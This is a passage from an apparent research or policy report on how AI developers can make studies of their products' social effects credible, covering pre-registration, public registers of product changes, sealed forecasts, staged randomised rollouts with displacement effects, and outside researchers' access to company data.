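Bak-Coleman and colleagues also complain of a double standard. Meta's researchers had accepted p-values below 0.1 in a study of Facebook's benefits for wellbeing, and used the usual 0.05 when claiming that the platform raised turnout. The Trump result would have been significant by either standard. This is a fair criticism of Meta's research as a whole, but it doesn't show bias in the election study, where academics had the final say on the analysis plan and Meta couldn't block publication. Pre-registration fixes the threshold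 within each study, but a company can still choose a more lenient threshold for good news than for bad. A developer could avoid this suspicion by registering a single rule for all its impact studies. If it made an exception, a looser threshold would be easier to justify for harms than for benefits, since missing a real harm may be worse than investigating a false alarm.

### What a plan leaves open

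A company can run pilots in private and register only the design that gives the answer it wants. If a chatbot made people lonelier after eight weeks but not after two, a company that learned this from its pilots could register a two-week trial, follow the plan exactly and truthfully report that it found no harm. Pilots also have innocent uses. Phang and colleagues ran one with about 100 people before registering the ChatGPT trial, largely to fix technical problems and improve the instructions. If companies attached their pilot results to the registration, readers could judge whether the design was chosen to get a particular result.

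Registration also can't broaden a narrow question. The ChatGPT trial's two registered questions were about how people used the chatbot, not whether they used it. They also allowed many comparisons. Comparing the engaging voice with two other modes, and personal tasks with two other kinds, on four outcomes gives 16. In a good plan, researchers specify which comparison matters most and how they will correct for the rest.

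Finally, a registry shows outsiders that a study exists, so they can ask what became of it, but only if the company registers the study. If Meta had registered Project Mercury, its study of people who stopped using Facebook, the public would have known about it years before the court filings.

### Comparing a plan with the published report

Google's trial of its Gemini chatbot in Sierra Leone is an example of a developer's study with a public plan. Teachers in randomly chosen classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their maths lessons. The feature asks pupils questions instead of just giving answers. Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga registered the trial on 18 September 2025, before the lessons began on 6 October (*Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning on Students’ Mathematics*, 2025). Fab AI's analysis plan of the same name gives the details,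 and Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the results.

| | Plan | Main text of the report |
|---|---|---|
| **Main outcome** | Maths scores at the end of the term | The same |
| **Overall effect** | Two main estimates, read together: one for everyone who took the final test, one for pupils who took both tests | One main estimate, a gain of 0.258 standard deviations (p = 0.029), and a version adjusted for demographics |
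| **Differences between pupils** | English comprehension, grade, gender and age | Maths ability at the start, with other characteristics in an appendix |
| **Product** | Gemini Guided Learning, with no model version | Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks, then Gemini 3.0 Pro for three |

The main outcome didn't change, which is the most important thing to check. But the finding that stronger pupils gained more wasn't among the planned comparisons, so it is exploratory. Google is unlikely to have picked it as good news, because it wants the product to help pupils who are behind. The finding's p-value of 0.002 would also stay well below 0.05 even after multiplying by five or six to allow for the other comparisons. Google has since registered a trial of science lessons in India (*Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning on Students’ Science* (2026)), which could test whether the pattern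 holds.

The plan also helps readers judge how precise the result is. Fab AI expected the trial to have at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.257 standard deviations or more. The published confidence interval, from 0.027 to 0.488, implies that the effect would have had to be about 0.33 for the trial to have that chance. Less precise trials are more likely to overestimate the effects they detect, so the real gain may be smaller than the estimated 0.258.

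A registry can show when a plan arrived, but not who had already seen the data. Readers therefore still have to trust Fab AI's statement that it finished its plan before it had access to the final test scores.

The new model arrived on 18 November, two thirds of the way through the trial. Google and Fab AI deliberately let classes use the latest version, as an ordinary school would, and they published the date. The classes without Gemini studied over the same weeks, so the trial still gives a fair estimate of the effect of having Gemini that term. It can't show how much each model contributed. A short extra test in the week of the change would have helped, although pupils' later learning would still have built on what they had learned with the earlier model.

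### A public register of product changes

Most developers' studies give readers less information about the product than this one did. The 2020 Facebook feed experiment was also pre-registered, but Meta made 63 emergency changes while it ran, and nobody had registered those. Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, and warn that a company could alter its algorithm to look better while it knows researchers are studying it.

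A developer could instead keep a dated public register of four kinds of change:

- the model version that answers users
- the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions the model receives before each conversation
- default settings, such as whether the chatbot remembers earlier conversations
- safety measures, such as when it suggests a crisis line

Each entry would give the time of the change, the countries and subscription plans it affected, and the share of users who received it. For example, ChatGPT changed in late April 2025, so a researcher who saw loneliness jump that week could find the change in the entries.

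For a particular study, the developer would also promise either to freeze the product or to log every change. Freezing makes the result easier to interpret, but the version under study may be obsolete by the time the study is published. Withholding an urgent safety fix from participants would also be wrong, so a sensible compromise is to freeze everything except such fixes and log those. The researchers should say in advance how they will handle a change, so that they can't decide whether to include the affected weeks after seeing which choice gives the better result.

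Developers have reasonable objections to a full register. Details of a new safety filter could help people get around it, and published system prompts could help competitors. A developer may also run hundreds of small tests at once, so registering each one could be impractical. To address these objections, the developer could publish a short description of a sensitive change immediately and the full text later, and leave out tests that reach very few users unless those users are in a study.

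Making sure that the register is complete is harder. Outsiders could send the chatbot the same questions every day and look for unexplained shifts in its answers. They would need to repeat each question many times because the answers vary by chance, and they could still miss a change that affected only some users.

### A one-page plan for a study of loneliness

A useful plan can be short. *Coach not Crutch* (2024), a registration for an experiment on learning to write with AI, first states that its author has collected no data and then sets out the question. The plan below is for an imaginary chatbot trial. Its control group is modeled on the one in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a pre-registered experiment that compared an AI companion and a general assistant with a chatbot that could do only a few simple tasks.

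| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Question | Does eight weeks of access to a general chatbot change how lonely people feel? |
| Prediction | None. The test looks for a change in either direction |
| Participants | 1,900 adults who haven't used a chatbot in the past three months |
| Groups | A random half gets the full chatbot. The other half gets one that only converts units, does arithmetic and corrects grammar |
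| Main outcome | Score after eight weeks on the ULS-8, an established loneliness questionnaire |
| Other outcomes | Socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use, with q-values |
| Exclusions | Duplicate accounts only. The person who removes them doesn't know who is in which group |
| Analysis | Compare people in the groups they started in, adjusting for loneliness at the start but not for time spent chatting. The threshold is p < 0.05 for benefits and harms alike |
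| Stopping rule | Recruitment ends at 1,900 people. Only a safety board sees earlier results, and it can stop the trial only for serious harm |
| Product | The model and system prompt stay frozen. Any urgent safety fix goes in the public register within a day, and the researchers also report the last weekly survey before it |
| Publication | All results, including those from pilots, within six months of the final survey |

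If a quarter of the participants drop out, about 710 will remain in each group. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. Dropout could be much higher, since 61% of the people who joined the ChatGPT trial didn't finish it. The researchers should therefore keep surveying people who stop using the chatbot.

The plan makes no prediction because the researchers may not have one. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* also made no prediction about its general assistant, but it predicted that the companion would make people less lonely. The plan rules out adjusting for time spent chatting because doing so could undo the randomisation.

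### Sealed forecasts

When a public forecast comes true, it is hard to tell whether the forecast helped cause the outcome. Suppose a developer expects its next model to reduce the hiring of junior programmers by 6% within a year. The developer can seal the forecast, recording it now and revealing it after the year is over, so that the forecast doesn't influence employers.

The developer could leave a written copy of its forecast with a journal or a lawyer. It could also use a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but there is no known practical way to recover the text from its string or to find a different text that gives the same one. The developer publishes the string now and the forecast later, and anyone can then run the function on the forecast and check that the strings match.

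The developer should add a long random password to the text before running the function, and reveal the password with the forecast. Otherwise, people could guess the contents. A percentage between 0 and 100 with one decimal place has only 1,001 possible values, and if the rest of the wording is predictable, a computer can try them all almost instantly.

Sealing doesn't stop a developer from making ten forecasts and opening only the one that turns out to be right. To prevent that, the developer would need to publish a numbered list of its sealed forecasts, with the question each one answers and the date it will be opened. The developer also knows its own forecast and could adjust the product to make it come true, so the forecasters should ideally have no control over releases.

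A sealed forecast is a good way to test how well a developer understands its product. But a developer that expects a release to cause serious harm should not seal that forecast, because people need to know in time to prevent the harm, even if their reaction makes the forecast wrong.

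## What can a staged rollout measure?

If a developer releases a product to people in random order, researchers can measure its effect on those who get it first. Measuring the total effect of deployment is harder, because people who have the product may gain at the expense of people who don't. To detect that, developers have to vary access between whole markets, which takes many more people and a long time.

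### A tool that helps only until everyone has it

Suppose that in each of many cities, 100 copywriters share 1,000 jobs a month. A developer gives an AI writing tool to a share s of the copywriters in a city. Each user of the tool then wins 14 − 4s jobs, and each non-user wins 10 − 4s. The tool helps people win work but doesn't create any, so the total never changes:

100 × [s(14 − 4s) + (1 − s)(10 − 4s)] = 1,000

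| Share of copywriters with the tool | Jobs per user | Jobs per non-user |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10 |
| 25% | 13 | 9 |
| 50% | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 11 | 7 |
| 100% | 10 | – |

If the developer gives the tool to a random half of the copywriters in one city, users win 12 jobs each and non-users win 8. The developer could truthfully report that users won 50% more work than non-users. But once every copywriter has the tool, each wins 10 jobs, as many as before the rollout.

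Compared with copywriters in cities without the tool, users in the half-and-half city gained two jobs each and non-users lost two. This displacement grew by one job per non-user each time another quarter of the copywriters got the tool. Users had 13 jobs each when a quarter of copywriters had the tool, 12 when half did, and 11 when three quarters did. Researchers can extend this trend to predict 10 at full deployment, or check the prediction in a city where everyone has the tool.

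A very small test still has this problem. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes experiments in online retail with between 30,000 and 13 million people, and plays down the risk of interference because the people with AI made up only a small fraction of the platform's users. That is a good reason to trust the control group. If 1% of copywriters have the tool, non-users still win almost 10 jobs. But users win almost 14, so the test shows a gain of four jobs that would disappear at full deployment.

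Something similar may have happened on Freelancer.com. In April 2023, the site gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a tool that writes cover letters. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, estimate that access raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by 5.2%, though this result is fragile. They found no evidence that employers hired more people overall. Employers also began to pay less attention to how well a letter fitted the job. The correlation between fit and callbacks fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so the market changed even for workers who had never used it.

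### Six ways to stage a release

Developers can randomise access in several ways, and each answers a different question:

| Design | What chance decides | What it measures | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-level test | Which people get the product | The advantage of having it while a certain share of other people do | It misses displacement |
| Holdout group | Which users go without it after the release | The cost of missing out when nearly everyone else has it | People find substitutes |
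| Stepped wedge | The order in which whole regions or firms get it | The effect on a whole region or firm | There are few regions, and they may affect each other |
| Switchback | The days or weeks when a whole market has it | Effects that come and go quickly | Effects last into the "off" periods |
| Randomised encouragement | Who gets an invitation, a discount or training | The effect on people whom the encouragement persuades | Few people respond, or the encouragement has effects of its own |
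| Two-stage randomisation | The share of people in each area who get it, then which people | Gains to users, losses to non-users and the total effect | It needs many separate areas |

A holdout group can run for a year or more, so it can capture the combined effect of many small updates. But its results are easy to misread. If the developer releases the writing tool to everyone except one copywriter in each city, that person wins about 6 jobs and the others win about 10. The gap of four jobs is what a copywriter would lose by being the only one to give up the tool. It doesn't show that copywriters as a group have gained anything. For outcomes that depend mainly on a person's own use, such as how well they sleep, a holdout group should give a much closer estimate of the total effect.

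In a stepped wedge, whole cities get the writing tool at different times. When half the cities have it, copywriters in both groups win 10 jobs on average, which correctly shows that the tool creates no work. This result depends on clients hiring locally. If they can hire from anywhere, copywriters in the cities with the tool will take work from the other cities, and the comparison will be misleading in the same way as a test within one city.

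Switchbacks suit taxi and delivery apps, where a price change affects drivers within minutes and stops affecting them soon after the company reverses it. They suit AI assistants less well because people learn from using an assistant. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer support workers who used an AI assistant. When software failures took the assistant away, they were still more productive than they had been before they first got it. A switchback would use such periods as the baseline for work without AI, and so underestimate the benefit.

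Encouragement is useful when a product is already available to everyone and the developer can't or won't take it away. Researchers divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in use:

effect on those persuaded = difference in average outcome / difference in share using the product

Suppose an email raises use of a tool from 20% to 50%, and the people who received it save an average of 3 minutes a day more than those who didn't. The tool then saves the people whom the email persuaded an average of 3 / 0.3 = 10 minutes a day. The calculation assumes that the email affects people only by getting them to use the tool. That is plausible for time saved, but less so for mood, since an email praising the tool may also change how people expect to feel.

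### Why it takes so many people to randomise cities

People in the same city share employers, prices and local news, so their outcomes tend to be similar. If researchers randomise whole cities, they have to multiply the number of people in the study by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of participants in each city and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in the outcome that comes from differences between cities. With 1,000 people per city and a ρ of only 0.01, the multiplier is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. A trial that needs 1,420 people when it randomises individuals would need about 15,600, or 16 cities of 1,000 people.

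Adding more people in the same cities adds little precision. Each city provides no more information than 1/ρ independently chosen people, which is 100 in this example. A trial in ten cities can therefore be no more precise than an ordinary trial of 1,000 people, even if all ten million residents take part. This is a problem for AI developers, who have a huge number of users but a limited number of cities and countries. Researchers can recover some precision by comparing each city with its own past, or by grouping similar cities before they randomise.

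### Job counselling in 235 French labour markets

The best-known experiment on displacement tested a French job counselling programme for unemployed graduates. The Ministry of Labour paid private agencies to give intensive counselling to people under 30 who had at least a two-year degree and had been out of work for about six months or more. In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) used two-stage randomisation. They sorted 235 local labour markets into groups of five similar areas, and within each group they randomly assigned one area to each of five shares of eligible graduates to be offered counselling (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). They then randomly chose which graduates in each area would receive the offer.

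Eight months later, graduates with an offer of counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than graduates in the same areas without one. A user-level test would have measured only this difference, making the programme look like a success. But the graduates without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than those in areas with no programme at all. The net gain for people with an offer was therefore only about 0.4 points, and some graduates without an offer missed out on stable jobs because of the programme.

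The loss of 2.1 points is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level. Displacement should have been worse in areas that offered counselling to more people, but Crépon and colleagues couldn't detect this, perhaps because the study was too small. Their main analysis included 11,806 people, and only about 43% of the unemployed graduates who were offered counselling took it up. The displacement was much clearer where jobs were scarce. According to J-PAL, a research network based at MIT, graduates who weren't offered counselling were 7.7 points less likely to have a stable job in the most competitive markets. The direct benefit of counselling had disappeared by twelve months.

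Two features of this experiment would be hard to reproduce with AI. The researchers could treat each area as a separate labour market, since only 17% of eligible graduates who found work had to move for it. Freelancers who work online have no such boundaries, so a developer might have to randomise by language or type of work instead. For most of the study, the control group also couldn't get the same help elsewhere. That changed in July 2008, when the ministry launched a second programme that paid the agencies better. The agencies nearly stopped offering the first programme and began enrolling members of its control group in the second. Crépon and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out the later recruits. An AI developer would have trouble finding an unaffected period, because its rivals are always releasing new products.

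### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Some rollouts produce useful evidence even though nobody planned an experiment. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it admitted the general public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined Facebook's arrival dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a long-running student health survey. They used difference-in-differences to compare colleges that had just gained access with colleges whose access had not changed.

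Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which the researchers estimate is equivalent to depression rising from 25% of students to 27%. About 85% of students joined once their college had access, so the study measures what happens when nearly a whole community adopts a product, including any effect on those who stay out. Experiments that pay individuals to leave social media can't measure this. The results were similar, though. The estimated effect on severe depression was 0.07 standard deviations, and an earlier experiment that paid people to leave Facebook had found an effect of 0.09 on feeling depressed. This suggests that people's own use mattered more than their friends' use, though the two studies covered different people and years.

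Facebook didn't choose the order at random. It reached more selective colleges first, and their students already had worse mental health. The method allows for a constant gap like this one, and mental health wasn't already getting worse at colleges about to receive Facebook. But if something else had harmed students at selective colleges just as Facebook arrived, the estimated effect of Facebook could have included that harm. The results apply to Facebook as it was from 2004 to 2006, before it had features such as news pages.

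### When early adopters become the control group

Researchers often analyse staggered releases with a two-way fixed-effects regression:

outcome = place effect + date effect + β × (1 if the product has arrived, 0 if not) + error

The place effect accounts for lasting differences between places, and the date effect accounts for changes that affect every place at once. β is meant to be the effect of the product. This works if the product's effect is the same everywhere and stays constant after the product arrives. If the effect grows over time, β can be badly wrong.

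Suppose a chatbot makes people 1 point lonelier in the first month after its release and 3 points lonelier by the second. City A gets it in month 2 and City B in month 3. Nothing else affects loneliness, so the change since month 1 looks like this:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| City B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The regression averages two comparisons. Between months 1 and 2, loneliness rises by 1 in City A and stays flat in City B, which correctly gives an effect of +1. Between months 2 and 3, the regression uses City A as the control group for City B. Loneliness rises by 1 in City B, but by 2 in City A, where the effect is still growing. This gives an effect of −1. The average is zero, so the regression estimates no effect even though the chatbot has made people lonelier in both cities.

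The usual correction is to compare places that have just received the product only with places that don't have it yet. Several newer estimators do this, including one by Callaway and Sant'Anna and one by Sun and Abraham. In the example, they keep the first comparison and drop the second, which leaves the correct answer of +1 for the first month. But they can't estimate the effect in the second month, because by then City B has the chatbot too.

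In the Facebook study, the ordinary regression showed a fairly flat effect after Facebook arrived, while the corrected estimates grew over time. But Braghieri and colleagues could follow that growth for only two survey periods, because they then ran out of colleges without Facebook to compare against. Similarly, if a rollout reaches everyone within six months, no regression can use it to measure effects over two years.

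### AI assistants for support workers and programmers

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied an AI assistant that a business software company introduced to its support workers, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Only two people were available to train the workers, so access spread slowly. The study covered 5,172 workers, of whom 1,636 got the assistant. Workers with it resolved 2.5 customer problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it.

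Most of that gap wasn't due to AI. Managers chose who went first, and the workers they chose had already been resolving 2.0 problems an hour. After adjusting for differences between workers, their experience and the date, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond estimated a gain of 0.30 an hour, or 15%. The corrected estimators gave similar results, probably because the effect levelled off after the second month. The researchers say their study wasn't designed to show how AI affects total employment or wages. If each worker can handle 15% more problems, the company could employ fewer people or offer more support.

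In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed three randomised company trials of GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as programmers type. The outcome was the number of pull requests, which are completed pieces of work submitted for review.

| Company | Programmers | Design | Increase in pull requests among users (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
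| Microsoft | 1,746 | Random access from September 2022 to April 2023 | 27% (13) |
| Accenture | 320 | Random access from July to December 2023 | 18% (19) |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 3,054 | Everyone invited within about six weeks, in random order | 54% (43) |
| Combined | | | 26% (10) |

The combined estimate has a confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%, so Copilot probably helped, but by an uncertain amount. The staggered rollout was the largest of the three trials but the least informative. It contributed only about 6% of the weight in the combined result because its random order lasted such a short time.

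In Microsoft's trial, by contrast, programmers were slow to start using Copilot. Only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but Microsoft ended the trial early, in April, after programmers in the control group asked for Copilot too. Copilot use therefore differed greatly between the groups for only a few months. By January 2024, 64% of the former control group had adopted Copilot, compared with 76% of the group that got it first.

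A second trial at Accenture collapsed when the company laid off 42% of the participants. Cui, Demirer and colleagues calculate that including this trial would lower the combined gain from 26% to 21%, based on a rough estimate of who had used Copilot. They deserve credit for reporting this, but some of them work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they registered the study retrospectively.

### A hospital experiment with two levels of chance

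Few AI experiments have tested for interference directly. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one that did, a pre-registered, month-long trial covering more than 10,000 visits at a large public hospital in China. The researchers randomly divided the doctors into two groups. In one group, a random half of each doctor's patients could use a medical chatbot before their appointment, and in the other, no patients could.

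The chatbot recommended diagnostic tests without reservations 94.5% of the time, but it usually attached warnings when it discussed medicines. Patients with access to it were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription, from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a test, from a baseline of 23%. Only 17% of patients with access used the chatbot, so the estimated drop in users' chance of getting a prescription is about 27 points (4.6 / 0.17). The researchers link the chatbot's caution to developers' fear of legal liability. If so, an update that relaxed its warnings about medicines could change the result, even if the hospital and its patients stayed the same.

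To look for interference, Chen and colleagues compared patients without access in the two groups of doctors. If talking to well-prepared patients had changed how doctors work, these patients should have received different care in the first group than in the second. They didn't. This is reassuring, but if 17% of half the patients used the chatbot, only about one in twelve of the first group's patients used it. With the same share of users in the copywriter example, each non-user would lose about a third of a job, which would be easy to miss. The researchers limit their conclusion to the level of use in their experiment. Both groups of doctors also worked in the same hospital, so the comparison would miss any change that affected all of them, such as longer queues for tests.

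### Could a frontier AI developer do this?

The developers of the most advanced models already release products in stages, because they have limited computing power and want to catch faults early. Turning these stages into experiments would be technically easy, but it would be harder to get useful answers from them.

People without one company's product can often use another's. When Freelancer.com introduced its cover-letter tool, GPT-4 had been available for five weeks, and Cui, Dias and Ye had to assume that GPT-4's effect on the workers had already levelled off. Suppose using any AI assistant saves an hour a day. If 90% of people with access to a new chatbot use some assistant, and 60% of the holdout group use a rival's, the measured saving will average 0.3 hours a day per person. That is a correct measure of what the new chatbot adds to those already available. But if every developer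 ran the same experiment, each might find that its own product made little difference, even if AI as a whole had changed people's lives. A staged rollout works better for a feature that no rival offers yet.

The effects may also take longer to appear than the developer is willing to wait. In 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba tested an AI agent that handled customer chats under human supervision. According to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), 302 of 647 support workers had the agent for 17 days, and the rest got it the next day. That may be long enough to measure the speed of a chat, but too short to show whether workers lose skills or leave. Longer trials are possible. The registry entry *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* describes one in which a large technology company withheld a set of AI tools from some of its sales and support staff for several quarters.

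A long-running holdout group doesn't have to be large. About 3,100 people are enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, provided the comparison group is much bigger and everyone in the holdout group answers the surveys and stays away from the product. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could hold back ten times that number without most people noticing. Keeping those people away from the product and its rivals for a year is harder. A holdout group can include people who have never had the feature and so, unlike participants in withdrawal experiments, have no habits to break.

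The developer also chooses the order of release, and its commercial reasons can bias the result. It may start with its highest-paying customers, or with countries that have few regulations. The bias can go either way. At the software company, managers gave the assistant to stronger workers first. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), another study at Alibaba, found that the workers with the lowest customer ratings improved their ratings most when they got an AI assistant. A company that started with its weakest workers would therefore overestimate the average gain. A developer can avoid bias in either direction by drawing the order by lottery and publishing it before the release. It can leave out countries where it has legal reasons to wait and randomise the rest.

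Smaller companies may find all this too expensive. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) points out that companies willing to randomise whole teams or offices tend to be large and rich, which leaves out the smaller workplaces where most people work. The paper proposes simulating employees with AI first to narrow the options. That may help a company choose what to test, but it can't replace the test, because the simulated employees' reactions are predictions.

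### Is it fair to make people wait?

If a product is useful, everyone in the control group loses something by waiting. They may also refuse to wait, as Microsoft's programmers and some of those in METR's trials did. When people compete with each other, a partial release can leave those without the product worse off than no release would. In the half-and-half city, the copywriters without the tool lost two of their ten jobs because the developer had given it to their rivals. A developer that expects this harm should keep the experiment short, and could compensate the people who lose work.

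But developers often can't serve everyone at once. The software company had two trainers, and Facebook had limited server capacity. Someone then has to wait, and a lottery is at least as fair as giving priority to favoured customers. It adds no delay and lets the developer measure whether the product helps. The case for making people wait is also stronger when nobody knows whether the product helps, so a chatbot that may ease or deepen loneliness is a good candidate for a trial. But a developer should immediately give everyone a fix that stops a chatbot from encouraging self-harm.

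A developer that could serve everyone but holds some people back purely for research needs a better justification than one that can't yet serve everyone. Asking for consent helps, but people who agree to wait may care less about the product than those who refuse, which can bias the comparison. The developer can avoid most of this bias by asking before the lottery and randomising only those who agree, though the result will then apply only to people like them.

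Delaying a model for safety reasons doesn't by itself create a control group. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. During such a pause, nobody in the general public has the new model. If the company later releases it to everyone at once, researchers can only compare people's lives before and after the release, as in Anthropic's wellbeing survey.

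Anthropic could learn more from the same delay by ending it in random order, with some regions getting the model a month or two before others. It would learn less from giving carefully vetted organisations early access, because they differ from everyone else in ways that affect the results. The random rollout should start only once the company considers the model safe enough that it would be willing to release it to all of those regions at once.

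## What does outside access to a developer's data restore?

Outside access lets other people check a developer's calculations and study questions the developer didn't choose. Few of the arrangements available in 2026 allow both. Even complete access can't show what users' lives would have been like without the product. Researchers who need a company's permission to continue may also avoid findings it would dislike.

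### Five ways to get data

The table runs roughly from the access that lets outsiders check least to the access that lets them check most:

| Form of access | Who chooses the question | Who can tell whether data are missing | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals | The developer | Only the developer | Nobody |
| Company-approved project | The researcher, if the developer approves | Mainly the developer | Possibly the developer, depending on the contract |
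| Secure data room | The researcher, if whoever runs the room approves | The researcher can spot some gaps in the records | Whoever runs the room, ideally only to protect privacy |
| Access required by law | The researcher, if a regulator approves | A regulator can investigate | Not the developer |
| Data gathered without the company | The researcher | The researcher, for the people in the sample | Nobody, though the company may block the method |

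Researchers have the most freedom in the last row, but they usually reach only a few thousand users that way, while the developer has records of every user.

### Published totals and the noise in them

*OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides figures on ChatGPT use, compiled for OpenAI, that anyone can download and adapt. OpenAI presents Signals as a complement to official statistics and academic research, but outsiders can't sort the underlying conversations into different categories. OpenAI's "practical guidance" category, for example, doesn't separate questions about symptoms from questions about religious practice, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) point out in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a paper that shares its main title with OpenAI's own. If people in one country began asking about illness instead of prayer, the published share for practical guidance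 might not change.

OpenAI also adds random noise to the Signals figures, using a method called differential privacy. The method limits how much one person's data can change the chance of any published result:

P(result with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her data)

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy but requires more noise. For a simple count of people, the usual method adds an error with a standard deviation of about √2/ε, which is about 14 people when ε is 0.1.

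An error of 14 doesn't matter in a country where 100,000 users have asked about losing their job, but in a town where 20 have asked, the published figure could easily be 6 or 34. If the true number rose from 20 to 30, nobody could tell from the published figures, because the difference between two such figures has a standard deviation of 20. The noise is the same size for every group, so it most distorts the figures for small groups, such as people with a rare illness. Published totals are therefore a poor way to detect a product that badly harms only a few people.

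### OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange

OpenAI (2026) launched its Economic Research Exchange on 8 June to let outside economists work with its data. In the call for proposals, it offered each project a $25,000 grant and $7,500 a month for a research assistant, or $115,000 for a year-long project. Researchers get approved usage data under a confidentiality agreement. They or their assistants, not OpenAI's staff, must do the analysis.

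OpenAI says it will not share conversation data "under any circumstances". This protects users, but researchers can't check the labels they receive. If OpenAI's classifier has marked someone's conversations as work, a researcher can't read them to see whether the label is right.

Researchers control study design and analysis. They propose their own questions, which OpenAI judges partly by how relevant they are to its economics team's priorities. Those priorities include some awkward subjects, such as job displacement, market concentration and who isn't benefiting from AI.

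The publication terms are vaguer. Researchers must coordinate any publication through "the agreed OpenAI review path", which covers accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". A privacy check is necessary, and the company's staff may catch real mistakes, but almost any objection to an unwelcome finding could count as a request for more context. The call sets no deadline for the review and names nobody to settle disagreements. It also doesn't give OpenAI an explicit veto. The company describes the terms as preliminary, so the signed contracts may be clearer.

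Researchers also have to share intermediate findings with OpenAI, which gives the company time to prepare a response. The required written output can be a memo, so a project could meet its obligations without publishing a result.

OpenAI has since named 14 teams with 19 researchers, who don't seem to have been chosen to flatter the company. Antonin Bergeaud co-wrote the French study that found a larger fall in permanent hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found in 2025 that chatbots had barely changed Danish workers' pay or hours, which is reassuring about job losses but unhelpful to a company that promotes its products as raising productivity.

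In late November, OpenAI's list of teams included names and institutions but no project titles or papers. It is too early to criticize the Exchange for the lack of papers, because OpenAI planned to choose the projects by 31 July and expected even the short ones to take two to six months. But OpenAI could publish the titles now with little effort, which would let outsiders notice if a project disappeared.

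### What other programmes offer

Other developers offer more money but less data:

| Programme | Money | Access offered | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Exchange | $25,000 per project, plus $7,500 a month | Usage data, but no conversations | Through OpenAI's review |
| Anthropic's Economic Futures Research Fund | Mostly $5 million to $30 million per project | No usage data in the published terms | Grantees share findings at key milestones |
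| Anthropic's wellbeing grants | $5 million in total | Models and technical support | Grantees publish their tests as open source |
| Google's AI and economy researchers | $100,000 each, unrestricted | Computing power and early access to models | No review in the published terms |

*A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's fund will spend $200 million, mainly on testing policies such as retraining, income support and guaranteed jobs. These projects could show what governments should do about AI's effects, but most won't measure the effects of Claude. The fund also invites experiments that introduce AI to randomly chosen companies or teams. These could come close to measuring Claude's effects because they have a real control group, which the Exchange's usage data alone can't provide.

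The fund won't directly support anything below $1 million, which rules out most small university projects. An earlier Anthropic programme suited them better, with grants of $10,000 to $50,000 and advice on analysing the company's Economic Index data, but it is no longer taking applications. The company says it struggled to manage many small grants.

Anthropic promises full independence to researchers who use its wellbeing grants to build tests of how models treat users. A model's replies to invented users can reveal a dangerous answer, but researchers need data on people to learn whether real users feel lonelier after six months. Anthropic's pilot with three outside groups came closer to providing this, because the groups could at least query real conversations through the company's tool.

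OpenAI has offered clearer terms on publication elsewhere. In November 2026, it pledged $2 million to a research network on AI and children. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*, the teams control their own conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings. OpenAI could adopt the same terms for the Exchange, with a separate check for privacy.

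Two of the eight scholars in Google's *AI and economy researchers* programme, Daniel Björkegren and Avinash Collis, are also on OpenAI's list, Collis as a part-time economist in residence. A researcher with two sponsors depends less on either one but is still not independent of the industry.

### Half the country was missing

Social Science One was the most ambitious attempt to give academics a company's data without giving the company control over their findings. Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, set it up with Facebook in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Charitable foundations paid for the research.

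King and Persily divided the academics into two groups. A small commission signed confidentiality agreements and gave up the right to publish from the data. In return, its members could ask Facebook what data it held. Other researchers proposed the studies and could publish without the company's approval. The split cleverly addressed a problem that later arose in the 2020 election project, where academics couldn't ask for data they didn't know existed.

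Facebook took almost two years to deliver the main dataset, partly because of privacy concerns. It covered about 38 million web links, with figures on how many people in different groups had seen or shared each. Researchers worked in a secure environment, and Facebook used differential privacy to add noise to the figures.

Noise of this kind can also make a relationship look weaker than it is. If a researcher uses noisy figures on exposure to predict something else, then

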